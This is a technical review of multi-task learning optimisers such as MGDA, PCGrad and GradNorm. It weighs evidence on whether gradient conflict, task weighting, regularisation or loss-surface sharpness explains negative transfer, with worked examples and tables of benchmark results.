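The researchers who designed these methods disagree about what goes wrong in joint training. Yu and colleagues, who introduced PCGrad, blame gradients that point in opposing directions, especially when one is much larger than the other and the loss is strongly curved. Chen and colleagues, who introduced GradNorm, blame tasks that learn at different speeds. Sener and Koltun, who brought an older method called MGDA to deep learning in 2018, start from the idea that tasks compete for the network's capacity. They treat joint training as a problem with several objectives instead of adding the losses into one.

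Trying only three weights for each of the forty CelebA attributes would take more than $10^{19}$ training runs, so a method that found a good balance in a single run would also be useful in practice, even if it trained considerably more slowly. Early results were encouraging, with Sener and Koltun reporting an average CelebA error of 8.25% for MGDA, compared with 9.62% for the plain sum.

With several objectives, there may be no single best model. Xin and colleagues say that one model dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Suppose three models have losses of (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4) on two tasks. The second dominates the third. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on which task matters more.

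Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the losses, with positive weights, is on the Pareto front. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), each point on the front can also be reached with some set of fixed weights. No optimiser can then beat well-chosen fixed weights and enough training.

Neural network losses are not convex, so training with fixed task weights can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose the only available models have losses on two tasks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Neither of the first two dominates the third. But for any weights that add up to 1, the third has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third. In principle, a specialised optimiser could find such compromises.

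### How MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm choose a step

An encoder with two parameters can have the task gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, which conflict because their inner product is $-1$. Their plain sum is $(0,1)$, and a small step of $-\eta(0,1)$ lowers task 2's loss by $\eta$ and leaves task 1's unchanged.

PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, it replaces $g_i$ with

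$$g_i' = g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$

Here that gives

$$g_1'=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(0.5,\,0.5),\qquad g_2'=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,\,1).$$

The corrected sum is $(0.5, 1.5)$. A step against it lowers task 1's loss by $0.5\eta$ and task 2's by $\eta$, whereas a step against the plain sum lowers them by 0 and $\eta$. But the PCGrad step is also longer, because the corrected sum has length 1.58 and the plain sum has length 1. Per unit of step length, PCGrad lowers task 1's loss by 0.32 and task 2's by 0.63, compared with 0 and 1 for the plain sum. At equal step length, PCGrad therefore moves some of the progress from task 2 to task 1, and the total loss falls slightly more slowly.

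MGDA looks for a step that helps every task. As *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines it, MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1.$$

In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the average is $(0.2, 0.4)$. A small step against this average lowers each loss by $0.2\eta$. If the shortest average is zero, no small step lowers every loss to first order, and the parameters are called "Pareto stationary". Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are some models that aren't on it.

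GradNorm leaves the gradients' directions alone and adjusts the task weights during training, so that slower tasks get larger gradients. For each task it calculates what fraction of the initial loss remains, then divides by the average fraction over all tasks to get $r_k$. It moves the weights gradually until the size of task $k$'s weighted gradient is close to

$$\bar G\,r_k^{\alpha},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average size of the weighted gradients and $\alpha$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Suppose one task still has 50% of its initial loss and another has 25%. The average is 37.5%, so $r$ is 1.33 for the slower task and 0.67 for the faster one. With $\alpha=1$, GradNorm makes the slower task's gradient twice as large as the faster one's. With $\alpha=0$, it makes them equal.

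PCGrad can also be written as a change of weights. The corrected sum above equals $2g_1+1.5g_2$, and Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad's update can always be written as a weighted sum like this. All three methods therefore amount to changing the task weights during training, and the practical question is whether this works better than choosing good weights at the start.

A combined gradient that works against one task is not a failure in itself. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that the plain sum of the task gradients can do this and still have the usual convergence guarantees, because following that sum is gradient descent on a single function.

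### The plain sum with regularisation

Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had given the plain sum too little regularisation. On CelebA, they added dropout to the network and tuned weight decay separately for each training method. They tested each network at the epoch with the highest average validation accuracy. No specialised method clearly beat the plain sum. The average error was 9.10% for the plain sum, 9.07% for PCGrad, 9.02% for GradDrop (which randomly drops gradient components whose signs differ between tasks) and 9.78% for MGDA.

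Three runs per method are too few to exclude a small advantage for PCGrad. Any such advantage would require much more training time, since PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum with forty tasks. The plain sum also performed about as well as the other methods on images of two overlapping digits, on Cityscapes and on simulated robot tasks. With fifty robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop.

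The researchers then repeated the CelebA experiment without dropout or weight decay. With the plain sum, training loss fell quickly on every task, and validation accuracy peaked early and then declined. The specialised methods over-fitted later. Stopping the plain sum at its peak matched their performance, and adding weight decay to it delayed over-fitting much as the specialised methods did. MGDA and IMTL, a method designed to take a step at equal angles to all the task gradients, ended with higher training losses than the plain sum.

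Kurin and colleagues therefore propose that specialised optimisers work partly as regularisers. If so, these optimisers outperform an over-fitted network trained on the plain sum of the task losses because they reach a different training loss.

Kurin and colleagues tested more directly whether resolving conflict matters. They replaced GradDrop's rule with a random one that ignored the signs of the gradients, and got very similar results on CelebA. At least for this method, the benefit did not depend on detecting disagreement between tasks.

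### More places to stop

MGDA and IMTL under-fit for a mathematical reason. Gradient descent on the sum of the task losses settles only where the task gradients add up to zero, whereas MGDA can also stop wherever some weighted average of them is zero.

Suppose the gradients of two tasks are $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their sum is $(2,0)$, so a step of gradient descent on the summed loss lowers task 1's loss by $6\eta$ and raises task 2's by $2\eta$. MGDA gives the gradients weights of ¼ and ¾, which makes their weighted sum zero, so it stops even though the total loss could still fall. PCGrad also stops, because the gradients point in opposite directions and its projection removes both entirely. Both methods can stop at such a point even if the network is large enough to fit both tasks almost perfectly.

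IMTL has still more stopping points, because its step must make the same angle with every task's gradient. Suppose three tasks have the gradients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. A step of $-\eta(1,1)$ would lower all three losses, but no direction in the plane makes the same angle with all three gradients, so IMTL stops. Gradients are unlikely to line up exactly like this in a network with millions of parameters, but they could come close enough to make IMTL's steps very small.

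Each method can stop at every point where the plain sum would, and at others too. Stopping at one of these other points leaves the training data less closely fitted, much as early stopping does. The proofs don't show where a method will actually stop, so Kurin and colleagues also measured the size of the summed gradient during the unregularised CelebA runs. Late in training it was largest for MGDA and IMTL, so they were settling at points where the plain sum would not have stopped. PCGrad and GradDrop showed the same effect more weakly. Both add randomness to the updates, which may also limit over-fitting.

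If MGDA and IMTL already regularise strongly, they should need less weight decay than the plain sum. MGDA did best with a tenth as much, but IMTL did best with the same amount. The IMTL result is weak evidence against the regularisation explanation, because the search covered only three values.

### Fixed weights and the Pareto front in translation

Xin and colleagues tested a different explanation, that researchers had compared specialised methods against badly chosen task weights. They trained a model to translate English into French and Chinese, and kept it small so that the languages would interfere. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points and tried six learning rates for each share, which made 54 models in all. The best of these models formed a Pareto front.

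MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm, IMTL and a method with random weights all produced models on this front, and none produced a model beyond it. In most runs the methods' task weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like training with fixed weights. Replacing Chinese with German gave similar results.

Romanian then replaced Chinese as the language trained with French. It had only 610,000 training examples, compared with about 41 million for French. The training losses again formed a Pareto front, in which a lower loss on one language meant a higher loss on the other, but the test losses did not. A mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best results on both languages, while the specialised methods ended up weighting the languages nearly equally and did significantly worse.

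The size of the Romanian dataset explains the difference. If each batch held 1,024 sentence pairs, a 30% share meant roughly 200 passes through the Romanian data over the whole run, and an equal share meant more than 300. A larger share lowers the training loss on Romanian further, but mainly through over-fitting. A smaller share regularises Romanian and leaves more of the training for French. An optimiser that balances progress on the training losses cannot account for this, because the two languages conflict only in those losses.

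The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that specialised methods are useful regularisers, because they did not provide enough regularisation for a small task that needed it.

Xin and colleagues suggest using the extra computation to train a larger model rather than to calculate a separate gradient for each task. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum of the task losses, ran about as slowly but improved results in both languages.

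However, the two critical studies disagree about equal weights. On Cityscapes, where the segmentation loss is about ten times the depth loss, Kurin and colleagues found that simply summing the losses was competitive. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2, and that well-chosen weights clearly beat the specialised methods. Kurin and colleagues chose a separate checkpoint for each metric, so each task could use its best epoch, which may have hidden some of the imbalance.

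### Why published gains disagree

Xin and colleagues also collected average CelebA errors from earlier studies. The table adds their own test results.

| Study | Plain sum | MGDA | GradNorm | PCGrad | GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun (MGDA) | 9.62% | 8.25% | 8.44% | – | – |
| GradDrop's designers | 8.71% | 10.82% | 8.68% | 8.72% | 8.52% |
| Yu and colleagues (PCGrad) | – | 8.95% | – | 8.69% | – |
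| IMTL's designers | 9.99% | 9.96% | 10.08% | 10.01% | – |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.10% | 9.78% | – | 9.07% | 9.02% |
| Xin and colleagues | 9.23% | 9.53% | – | 9.35% | – |

The error of the plain sum ranges from 8.71% to 9.99% across studies, a bigger difference than most of those between methods within a single study. MGDA is the best method in one row and the worst in another. MGDA, GradDrop and PCGrad each had the lowest error of the methods shown when its own designers ran the study.

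This can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated this search with different starting points, such as 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, and found that a coarse choice of learning rates matters six to seven times as much as the random seed. If the chosen grid happens to suit a new method but not the baseline, the new method will seem better by far more than the variation between seeds, and running more seeds won't reveal the mistake.

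Poor settings can also hide the benefits of a specialised method. On QM9, a dataset for predicting the properties of small molecules, *NTKMTL* (2025) found that a widely used set-up lowered the learning rate so quickly that networks stopped improving too soon. With a better schedule, both the single-task and joint networks improved. The gap between them stayed about the same for the plain sum, PCGrad and CAGrad, but narrowed considerably for several methods that set task weights from the losses.

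### Harder combinations of tasks

Gama and Grassi reply that the critics chose problems on which specialised methods make little difference. If two tasks have the same loss function, similar labels and similar learning speeds, their gradients will be about the same size, and most specialised methods will give the tasks nearly equal weights. Translation into two languages may be such a case.

They tested this on images of two overlapping digits. When the network had to classify both digits, or to redraw both, all the methods scored about the same as the plain sum, and nearly all of them ended with task weights close to one half. With two redrawing tasks, every method was about 20% worse than the single-task networks, so changing the optimiser still left substantial negative transfer.

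The result changed when the network had to classify one digit and redraw the other. Ten of fifteen alternatives to the plain sum scored better than it, and five scored worse. CAGrad, which stays close to the average gradient while favouring the task that would improve least, scored best. With the plain sum, classification was 1.0% worse than the single-task baseline and redrawing was 16.9% worse. With CAGrad, they were 1.7% and 2.6% worse. PCGrad barely improved on the plain sum, reducing the average deficit from 9.0% to 8.2%.

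Gama and Grassi compared the plain sum with IMTL on Cityscapes, making the problem harder in stages. The two methods performed about equally on the usual pair of tasks, even with a smaller encoder. IMTL did better when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and its advantage grew when they increased the number of classes from seven to 19.

They also trained a new network with the task weights fixed at the values a specialised method had reached by the end of training. The table shows the average gain over single-task networks.

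| Problem | Plain sum | Fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, redraw the other | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes, three tasks and 19 classes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| QM9, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

These results support both sides. The specialised methods clearly beat the plain sum, so equal weights are not always good enough. But fixed weights recovered most of the improvement, as Xin and colleagues would expect. In this experiment the specialised methods were useful mainly for finding the weights, which still matters when there are too many tasks for a grid search. Fixed weights were less reliable on QM9, where one set of weights gave results between about −50% and −95%.

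Some negative transfer remained. On QM9, the best joint network was still 53.6% worse on average than separate networks, although Gama and Grassi took their settings from earlier work, and the learning-rate problem that *NTKMTL* describes may affect these figures. On Cityscapes, EDM, a method related to MGDA, gave an overall gain of 0.2%, but segmentation was still about 1.7% worse than in a single-task network.

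Guo and colleagues found that specialised methods performed inconsistently across NYUD-v2 and PASCAL-Context. Simply scaling each task's loss according to the size of its gradient did about as well as a computationally intensive search for fixed weights.

Sometimes the tasks' gradients barely conflict, so a method that corrects conflicts has almost nothing to change. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) trained models that both interpret and generate images, and the gradients for the two abilities were nearly at right angles. PCGrad removes almost nothing from such gradients, so its update is practically their plain sum, even if one is much larger than the other. Models trained with the different methods in the comparison generated images of similar quality.

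For language models, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) argues that averaging over the whole network can hide gradient conflict. During reinforcement learning on several domains, conflict differed widely between parts of the network, so the paper applies PCGrad to each part separately.

### Training loss and which tasks improve

Tasks that improve under a specialised optimiser should reach a lower training loss if the optimiser helps by minimising the training losses better, and a higher one if it helps by stopping early. Mueller and colleagues checked this for MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm on FashionMTL, CIFAR-100 and Cityscapes. They used training on the plain sum of the task losses as the baseline and, for each task whose test performance changed significantly, compared that change with the change in the lowest training loss reached.

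The specialised methods often ended at a higher training loss than the plain sum, which supports Kurin and colleagues' finding that these methods stop early. But tasks with a lower minimum loss did not necessarily do better on the test set, and those with a higher minimum loss sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly changed test performance on only four tasks, and all four reached a higher minimum loss, whether their test performance rose or fell.

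Early stopping therefore doesn't fully explain what these methods do. It may still be part of the explanation, because stopping at a higher loss should help a task that would otherwise over-fit and hurt one that is still improving, as in the Romanian and French experiment. The minimum training loss can't distinguish these cases. It may also differ from the loss at the checkpoints used for the test scores, which were chosen for their validation results.

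A stricter test would be to plot test performance against training loss for the plain sum and for PCGrad on the same task. If PCGrad only stops early, its curve should follow the plain sum's and end sooner. If the curves separate, PCGrad has changed what the network learns at a given loss.

### The ordinary optimiser underneath

Specialised methods calculate a combined gradient and pass it to an ordinary optimiser, usually Adam. Adam updates the model using a running average of gradients, called momentum, which is typically 90% the previous average and 10% the new gradient. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that this averaging can undo the correction the specialised methods make to the gradient.

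In the earlier example, PCGrad turned the plain sum $(0,1)$ into $(0.5,1.5)$, which helps both tasks. Suppose the running average from previous steps is $(-0.5,1)$. The new average is

$$0.9\,(-0.5,\,1)+0.1\,(0.5,\,1.5)=(-0.4,\,1.05),$$

and a step against it raises task 1's loss. The corrections still accumulate over many steps, but no single step is guaranteed to avoid conflict.

Zhou and colleagues varied momentum on Cityscapes with four specialised methods, using both Adam and Muon. Muon is an optimiser that adjusts each update so that its main directions all have about equal strength. The scores below are averages over three seeds and apparently measure the average percentage loss relative to single-task networks, so lower is better.

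| Method | Adam, usual momentum | Adam, no momentum | Muon, usual momentum | Muon, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 33.4 |
| CAGrad | 12.4 | 9.1 | −2.4 | 120.8 |
| Nash-MTL | 24.9 | 20.7 | −4.2 | 92.9 |
| FairGrad | 4.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 55.9 |

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, removing momentum helped all four methods with Adam, though some of the differences are within the variation between seeds. With Muon, it made performance far worse. Their claim that less momentum consistently improves performance is supported only by the results for Adam and, less clearly, for a variant of Adam with weight decay.

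The choice of ordinary optimiser mattered as much as the choice of specialised method. Switching Nash-MTL from Adam to Muon improved its score by 29 points, more than the 21 points between the best and worst methods with Adam. With Muon, Nash-MTL and CAGrad did better on average than the single-task networks. This would be good evidence that the optimiser can remove negative transfer if the single-task networks also used Muon. If they used Adam, part of the gain may be because Muon suits this problem, and single-task training would improve too.

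*MAdam* (2026) also changes the ordinary optimiser, using a version of Adam designed for several objectives. Adding it to existing methods, including a weighted sum of losses, improved the overall result on all five multi-task benchmarks tested, including Cityscapes and NYUv2, except for methods that already balanced the tasks well. For those methods, the differences were within one standard deviation.

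Celik and colleagues reached competitive results without correcting gradients. Their method, MOSEL, trains with random task weights and feeds those weights into the network, so one trained network can produce a range of compromises between tasks. On three two-task problems with digits and clothing, MOSEL came closer to the best achievable error on both tasks than equal weights and most specialised methods did. The comparison somewhat favours MOSEL, because a range of solutions has more chances to come close than the single solution most of the other methods provide.

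They also measured training time on two CelebA attributes. MOSEL took about as long as training with equal weights, while MGDA and GradNorm took three times as long. Training two separate networks took only twice as long, so with two tasks, avoiding negative transfer altogether was quicker than trying to reduce it with MGDA or GradNorm, but it left two networks to store and run.

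## Whether gradient conflict or the shape of the loss surface accounts for transfer

If a joint and a single-task network perform differently at the same training loss, the loss alone can't explain the difference. Researchers studying batch size had already encountered this problem and proposed several explanations based on the shape of the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes as the parameters change. Mueller and colleagues tested three of these explanations on multi-task training, along with gradient conflict, the most common explanation of negative transfer.

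### Sharpness, Fisher information and gradient spread

Sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change to the parameters can cause. Mueller and colleagues use a version in which each parameter can move only in proportion to its own size:

$$\text{sharpness}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{B}\Big[\max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\rho|\theta_i|}L_k^B(\theta+\epsilon)-L_k^B(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $B$ is a batch of 128 training examples and $\rho$ is 0.001, so no parameter moves by more than 0.1%.

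Sharpness could matter because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from that for the training data. Suppose the training loss is $a\theta^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and the test loss is the same curve with its minimum at 0.1. A network that settles at 0 then has an excess test loss of 0.005 if the curvature $a$ is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100. Keskar and colleagues used this idea to explain why large batches gave lower test accuracy. Mueller and colleagues review several later studies, which found that sharpness doesn't reliably correlate with generalisation and depends heavily on the learning rate.

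The trace of the Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small parameter changes:

$$\text{Fisher trace}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\ \hat y\sim f(x)}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x),\hat y)\|^2\big].$$

The label $\hat y$ is drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities and is not the correct answer. For a yes-or-no network with a single weight and an input $x$, the trace is $p(1-p)x^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". With $x=10$, the trace is 25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 1 when $p$ is 0.99. Because the trace falls as a network's predictions become more confident, networks should be compared at similar losses.

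Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, found that a very large trace of the Fisher information matrix early in training coincides with poor generalisation at the end. Penalising the trace during training improved generalisation, which suggests that a large trace contributes to the poor generalisation.

Gradient spread measures how much the gradients of individual training examples differ from their average:

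$$\text{spread}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x),y)-\nabla_\theta L_k(\theta)\|^2\big].$$

If two examples both have the gradient $(1,0)$, the spread is 0. If their gradients are $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the average is the same but the spread is 4, and a small step against the average lowers the loss on the first example and raises it on the second. Mueller and colleagues call the spread "coherence", although a high value means the gradients are less coherent.

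Calculating every example's gradient separately is slow, so the spread of the gradients is estimated from batches. The average gradient of a batch of size $b$ has an expected squared length of about $\|\nabla L_k\|^2+\text{spread}/b$. If the squared length is 5 for batches of 16 and 1.25 for batches of 256, the spread is 64. Earlier theory suggested that training with small batches favours regions where the spread is low. Penalising the size of small-batch gradients also recovered the accuracy that networks lose when trained with large batches.

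### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

If one of these quantities explains transfer, joint training should lower it for tasks whose test performance improves and raise it for tasks whose test performance drops. The table shows how each quantity changed from single-task to joint training. It lists the tasks within each benchmark from the largest drop in test performance to the largest gain.

| Benchmark | Task | Transfer | Sharpness | Fisher trace | Gradient spread |
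|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Fruits and vegetables | negative | +0.17 | +8.11 | +789.95 |
| | Outdoor scenes | negative | +0.13 | −45.61 | +697.43 |
| | Large carnivores | negative | +0.04 | −212.92 | −0.26 |
| | Medium mammals | negative | +0.05 | +30.69 | +10.85 |
| | Fish | positive | +0.05 | +19.33 | +10.79 |
| | Invertebrates | positive | +0.07 | +19.80 | +1.42 |
| | Large herbivores | positive | +0.05 | +49.69 | +11.06 |
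| CelebA | Blurry | negative | +0.31 | +2.20 | +90.39 |
| | Eyeglasses | negative | +0.32 | +0.31 | +7.90 |
| | Grey hair | positive | +0.28 | +0.73 | +31.50 |
| | Double chin | positive | +0.33 | +0.51 | +33.78 |

Joint training led to sharper solutions on all of these tasks. Accuracy fell on the medium mammals task and rose on the fish task, yet sharpness increased by the same amount on both, and gradient spread increased by almost the same amount. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher trace often moved in the wrong direction, rising for all three tasks that gained accuracy and falling for two of the four that lost it. Mueller and colleagues conclude that none of the three quantities explains both positive and negative transfer on any benchmark.

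Their test mainly checks whether each quantity rose or fell, so it could miss a weaker relationship. The two CIFAR-100 tasks that lost the most from multi-task training also had the largest increases in sharpness and gradient spread. Over the seven tasks, the correlation between transfer and the change in sharpness is −0.72, but it depends on those two tasks. Among the other five, sharpness rose slightly more on average for the tasks that gained. A sharper solution may therefore accompany severe negative transfer but not moderate transfer in either direction.

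The remaining benchmarks provide less evidence. Neither Cityscapes task showed negative transfer, so there was no negative-transfer group to compare with the others. On GLUE, only STS-B showed negative transfer, and only by 0.01. Its sharpness rose by 190, compared with at most 0.16 for the other three tasks, but STS-B is a regression task and the others are classification tasks, so their losses are on different scales.

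The clothing pictures are a clearer counterexample. Joint training improved all three quantities or left them about the same, whether the auxiliary labels were correct or shuffled. Yet the network trained with shuffled labels had lower test accuracy than the single-task network.

Mueller and colleagues also checked whether the quantities explain the effects of specialised optimisers. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly changed test performance on four tasks. It reduced sharpness and the Fisher trace on all four, including those where performance got worse.

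### Changing the amount of conflict

Mueller and colleagues varied gradient conflict by training each of three CIFAR-100 target tasks in randomly chosen sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. At every epoch they calculated the cosine between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the task gradients, averaged over 200 random batches. A low cosine means the joint update points well away from the direction that lowers the target's loss fastest.

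Sets with more conflict had higher sharpness, a higher early Fisher trace and a larger gradient spread. Conflict changed how the network trained, but it had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Fish reached its highest accuracy in the set with the lowest cosine, where all three quantities were also highest.

This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from only three targets, with a few sets for each. With one set of each size, the four points for a target could show no correlation even if the true correlation were 0.9 or −0.9. If all twelve points were pooled and showed no correlation, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57.

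The cosine also depends on the number of tasks. If $K$ task gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between one of them and their sum is $1/\sqrt K$. It falls from 0.71 for two tasks to 0.22 for twenty, even though no two tasks conflict. On CIFAR-100, a larger set of tasks also gives the encoder more photographs. The benefit of those photographs could cancel some harm from conflict, so an experiment that changes both the conflict and the number of photographs can't show that conflict is harmless. Comparing task sets of the same size would be a better test.

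Royer and colleagues varied the learning rate and network size on the same forty CelebA tasks, and measured conflict as the share of pairs of task gradients with a negative cosine. They report that frequent conflict usually goes with a poor model, such as one at the start of training, but that among runs with less conflict, the amount doesn't track performance. Conflict often increased near the end of training while the loss kept falling. Mueller and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as a partial correlation between early conflict and transfer.

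They also found that network size affected gradient conflict much less than the learning rate did. On Taskonomy, the variance in the share of conflicting gradients was about 28 times as large when they varied the learning rate as when they varied the network's width. Yet joint training usually performed better relative to single-task training in larger networks, so a change in how often gradients conflict probably doesn't explain that improvement.

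One of their results compares tasks and shows that quick drawings stood out from the other DomainNet domains, both in how often their gradients conflicted with those of the others and in how they performed in joint training. This suggests that conflict can identify a task that fits very badly with the rest, but a single unusual domain is little evidence about more ordinary cases.

### Conflict within a single task

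Gradients also conflict when there is only one task. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* that a network learning to recognise cats may need to detect eyes in one photograph and paws in another. They used Cityscapes, NYUv2 and CelebA to compare the gradients of different tasks on the same image with those of the same task on different images.

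Gradients did not consistently conflict in direction more between tasks than between images. On Cityscapes, the cosines between tasks all fell within the range of the cosines between images. On CelebA, the cosines between tasks mostly had the wider range. Differences in gradient size were a more reliable sign of multi-task training, since they were larger between tasks than between images in every setting.

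*MorphAct* (2026) found a similar background level of conflict in a robot controller that combines a vision-language model with a module for choosing actions. In the vision-language part, gradients had a negative cosine in 47.8% of comparisons between tasks and 38.9% of comparisons within a task. In the action module, the figures were 48.3% and 42.7%. Conflict is common even within a task, so a rate of nearly half between tasks is much less concerning than it would seem on its own.

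*MorphAct* also measured how actual single-task updates changed the loss. Each of the 260 updates lowered the loss on its own batch, by 2.4% on average, but raised it on 22 to 46 of the other 64 tasks, with a median of 32, or half. The updates were therefore neither generally helpful nor generally harmful to other tasks, at least over a single step.

These comparisons show that a negative cosine isn't evidence of a problem unique to multi-task training. They don't prove that conflict between tasks is harmless, because the spread of gradients within a task may itself affect generalisation. Researchers proposed this effect to explain the batch-size results.

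### From one update to the final result

Gradient conflict predicts how a small update will change the target's training loss. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, tested whether it also predicts performance on new data. They trained a network on one DomainNet domain, either paintings or quick drawings, for 25,000 steps. From that checkpoint they took a single joint step,

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,(g_{\text{target}}+\lambda g_{\text{aux}}),$$

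using different batches and auxiliary weights $\lambda$ from 1/16 to 1. They compared validation performance after each step with that after a step on the target alone.

Gradient similarity was not strongly related to the change in performance. Some of the larger drops in performance occurred when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can improve generalisation even when its gradient opposes the target task's gradient, so conflict between tasks may sometimes act as regularisation too.

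The experiment isolates the effect of one update because every comparison starts from the same parameters. But most of the gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, so the results for strong agreement or conflict come from relatively few batches. The experiment also doesn't measure the cumulative effect of thousands of mildly conflicting updates.

In a separate experiment, Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained networks jointly for 25,000 steps with different auxiliary weights. They distinguish "weak" negative transfer, which a better weight can avoid, from "strong" negative transfer, which occurs at every positive weight. For paintings, a small auxiliary weight helped and a large one hurt, while for quick drawings every weight they tested hurt. In the two-task regression, a small enough weight always helps, so a weight below those tested might also have helped for quick drawings.

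They attribute the difference to a mismatch between the training data and the target's test data. They measure this mismatch as 1 minus the network's highest predicted probability, averaged over the test images. As the auxiliary weight increased, the measure first fell and then rose for paintings, but only rose for quick drawings. The explanation is plausible, but less accurate networks are often less confident. The measure may therefore reflect poor generalisation rather than explain it, and two target tasks aren't enough to tell which.

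### Gradient size and task weights

The strongest evidence that gradients contain useful information concerns their relative size. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, trained networks with 19 different sets of fixed task weights and recorded several properties of the gradients. Their measure of balance for two gradients is

$$\frac{2\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}{\|g_i\|^2+\|g_j\|^2},$$

which is 1 if they have equal lengths and 0.6 if one is three times as long as the other. Weightings with more balanced gradients tended to give better average performance relative to single-task networks. So did weightings with more balanced losses.

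They also found that good weightings had a low condition number. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the task gradients. For two gradients at right angles, it is simply the ratio of their lengths. For two gradients of equal length with cosine $c$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+|c|}{1-|c|}},$$

which is 3 whether the cosine is 0.8 or −0.8. A high condition number can therefore mean that the tasks strongly agree, strongly conflict or have gradients of very different sizes.

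*AutoScale* is compatible with Mueller and colleagues' result because it studies which weights suit a fixed set of tasks, while they keep the weights equal and study which tasks gain, or how the target task responds to different auxiliary tasks. Comparing weightings is also a poor way to test whether conflict in gradient direction matters, because task weights don't change the angle between the tasks' gradients at a given point.

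The choice of task weights can still account for a lot of negative transfer. In *AutoScale*'s three-task version of Cityscapes, a single-task network scored 66.7 on segmentation, while the joint network scored 54.2 with equal weights and 66.3 with the best of 20 sets of weights. Disparity error was 0.330 for the single-task network, and 0.392 with equal weights and 0.320 with the best set for the joint network. Picking the best of 20 exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but the 12-point gain on segmentation is far too large to dismiss as luck.

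Gradient size is a less reliable guide to which task has the most room for improvement. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. In one mixture, simple arithmetic had squared gradient lengths up to 33 times those of harder mathematics problems but improved least after the first half of training. In another, coding had the largest gradients but one of the smallest improvements in training reward.

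Wu, Samanta and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. Compared with equal sampling, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. This fits reasonably well with *AutoScale*, since the new sampling gave even more influence to tasks that already dominated the update. But they didn't test equalising the gradients, so the result doesn't show that doing so would have helped.

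### Gradients in language models

In large language models, gradients from different tasks are often nearly at right angles, but training on one task can still affect performance on another. Zhu and colleagues compared the total parameter changes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding. With reinforcement learning, the average cosine similarity between the changes for two tasks was about 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, the changes overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities between about 0.1 and 1 in absolute value.

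They explain the difference partly by how reinforcement learning weights the model's answers. Each answer's weight depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for the model's answers to the same problem. The weights add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out. Suppose two answers have gradients $s+d_1$ and $s+d_2$ and weights of 1 and −1. Their average contribution is $(d_1-d_2)/2$, which does not include the shared part $s$. This cancellation removes one source of overlap between tasks.

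When Zhu and colleagues trained on the four domains one after another, accuracy on logic fell from 31% to 9% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 43% with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also made changes to the model about 250 times as large as those from reinforcement learning, which could do far more damage even at the same angle, so the direction of the changes may not be the main reason for the difference.

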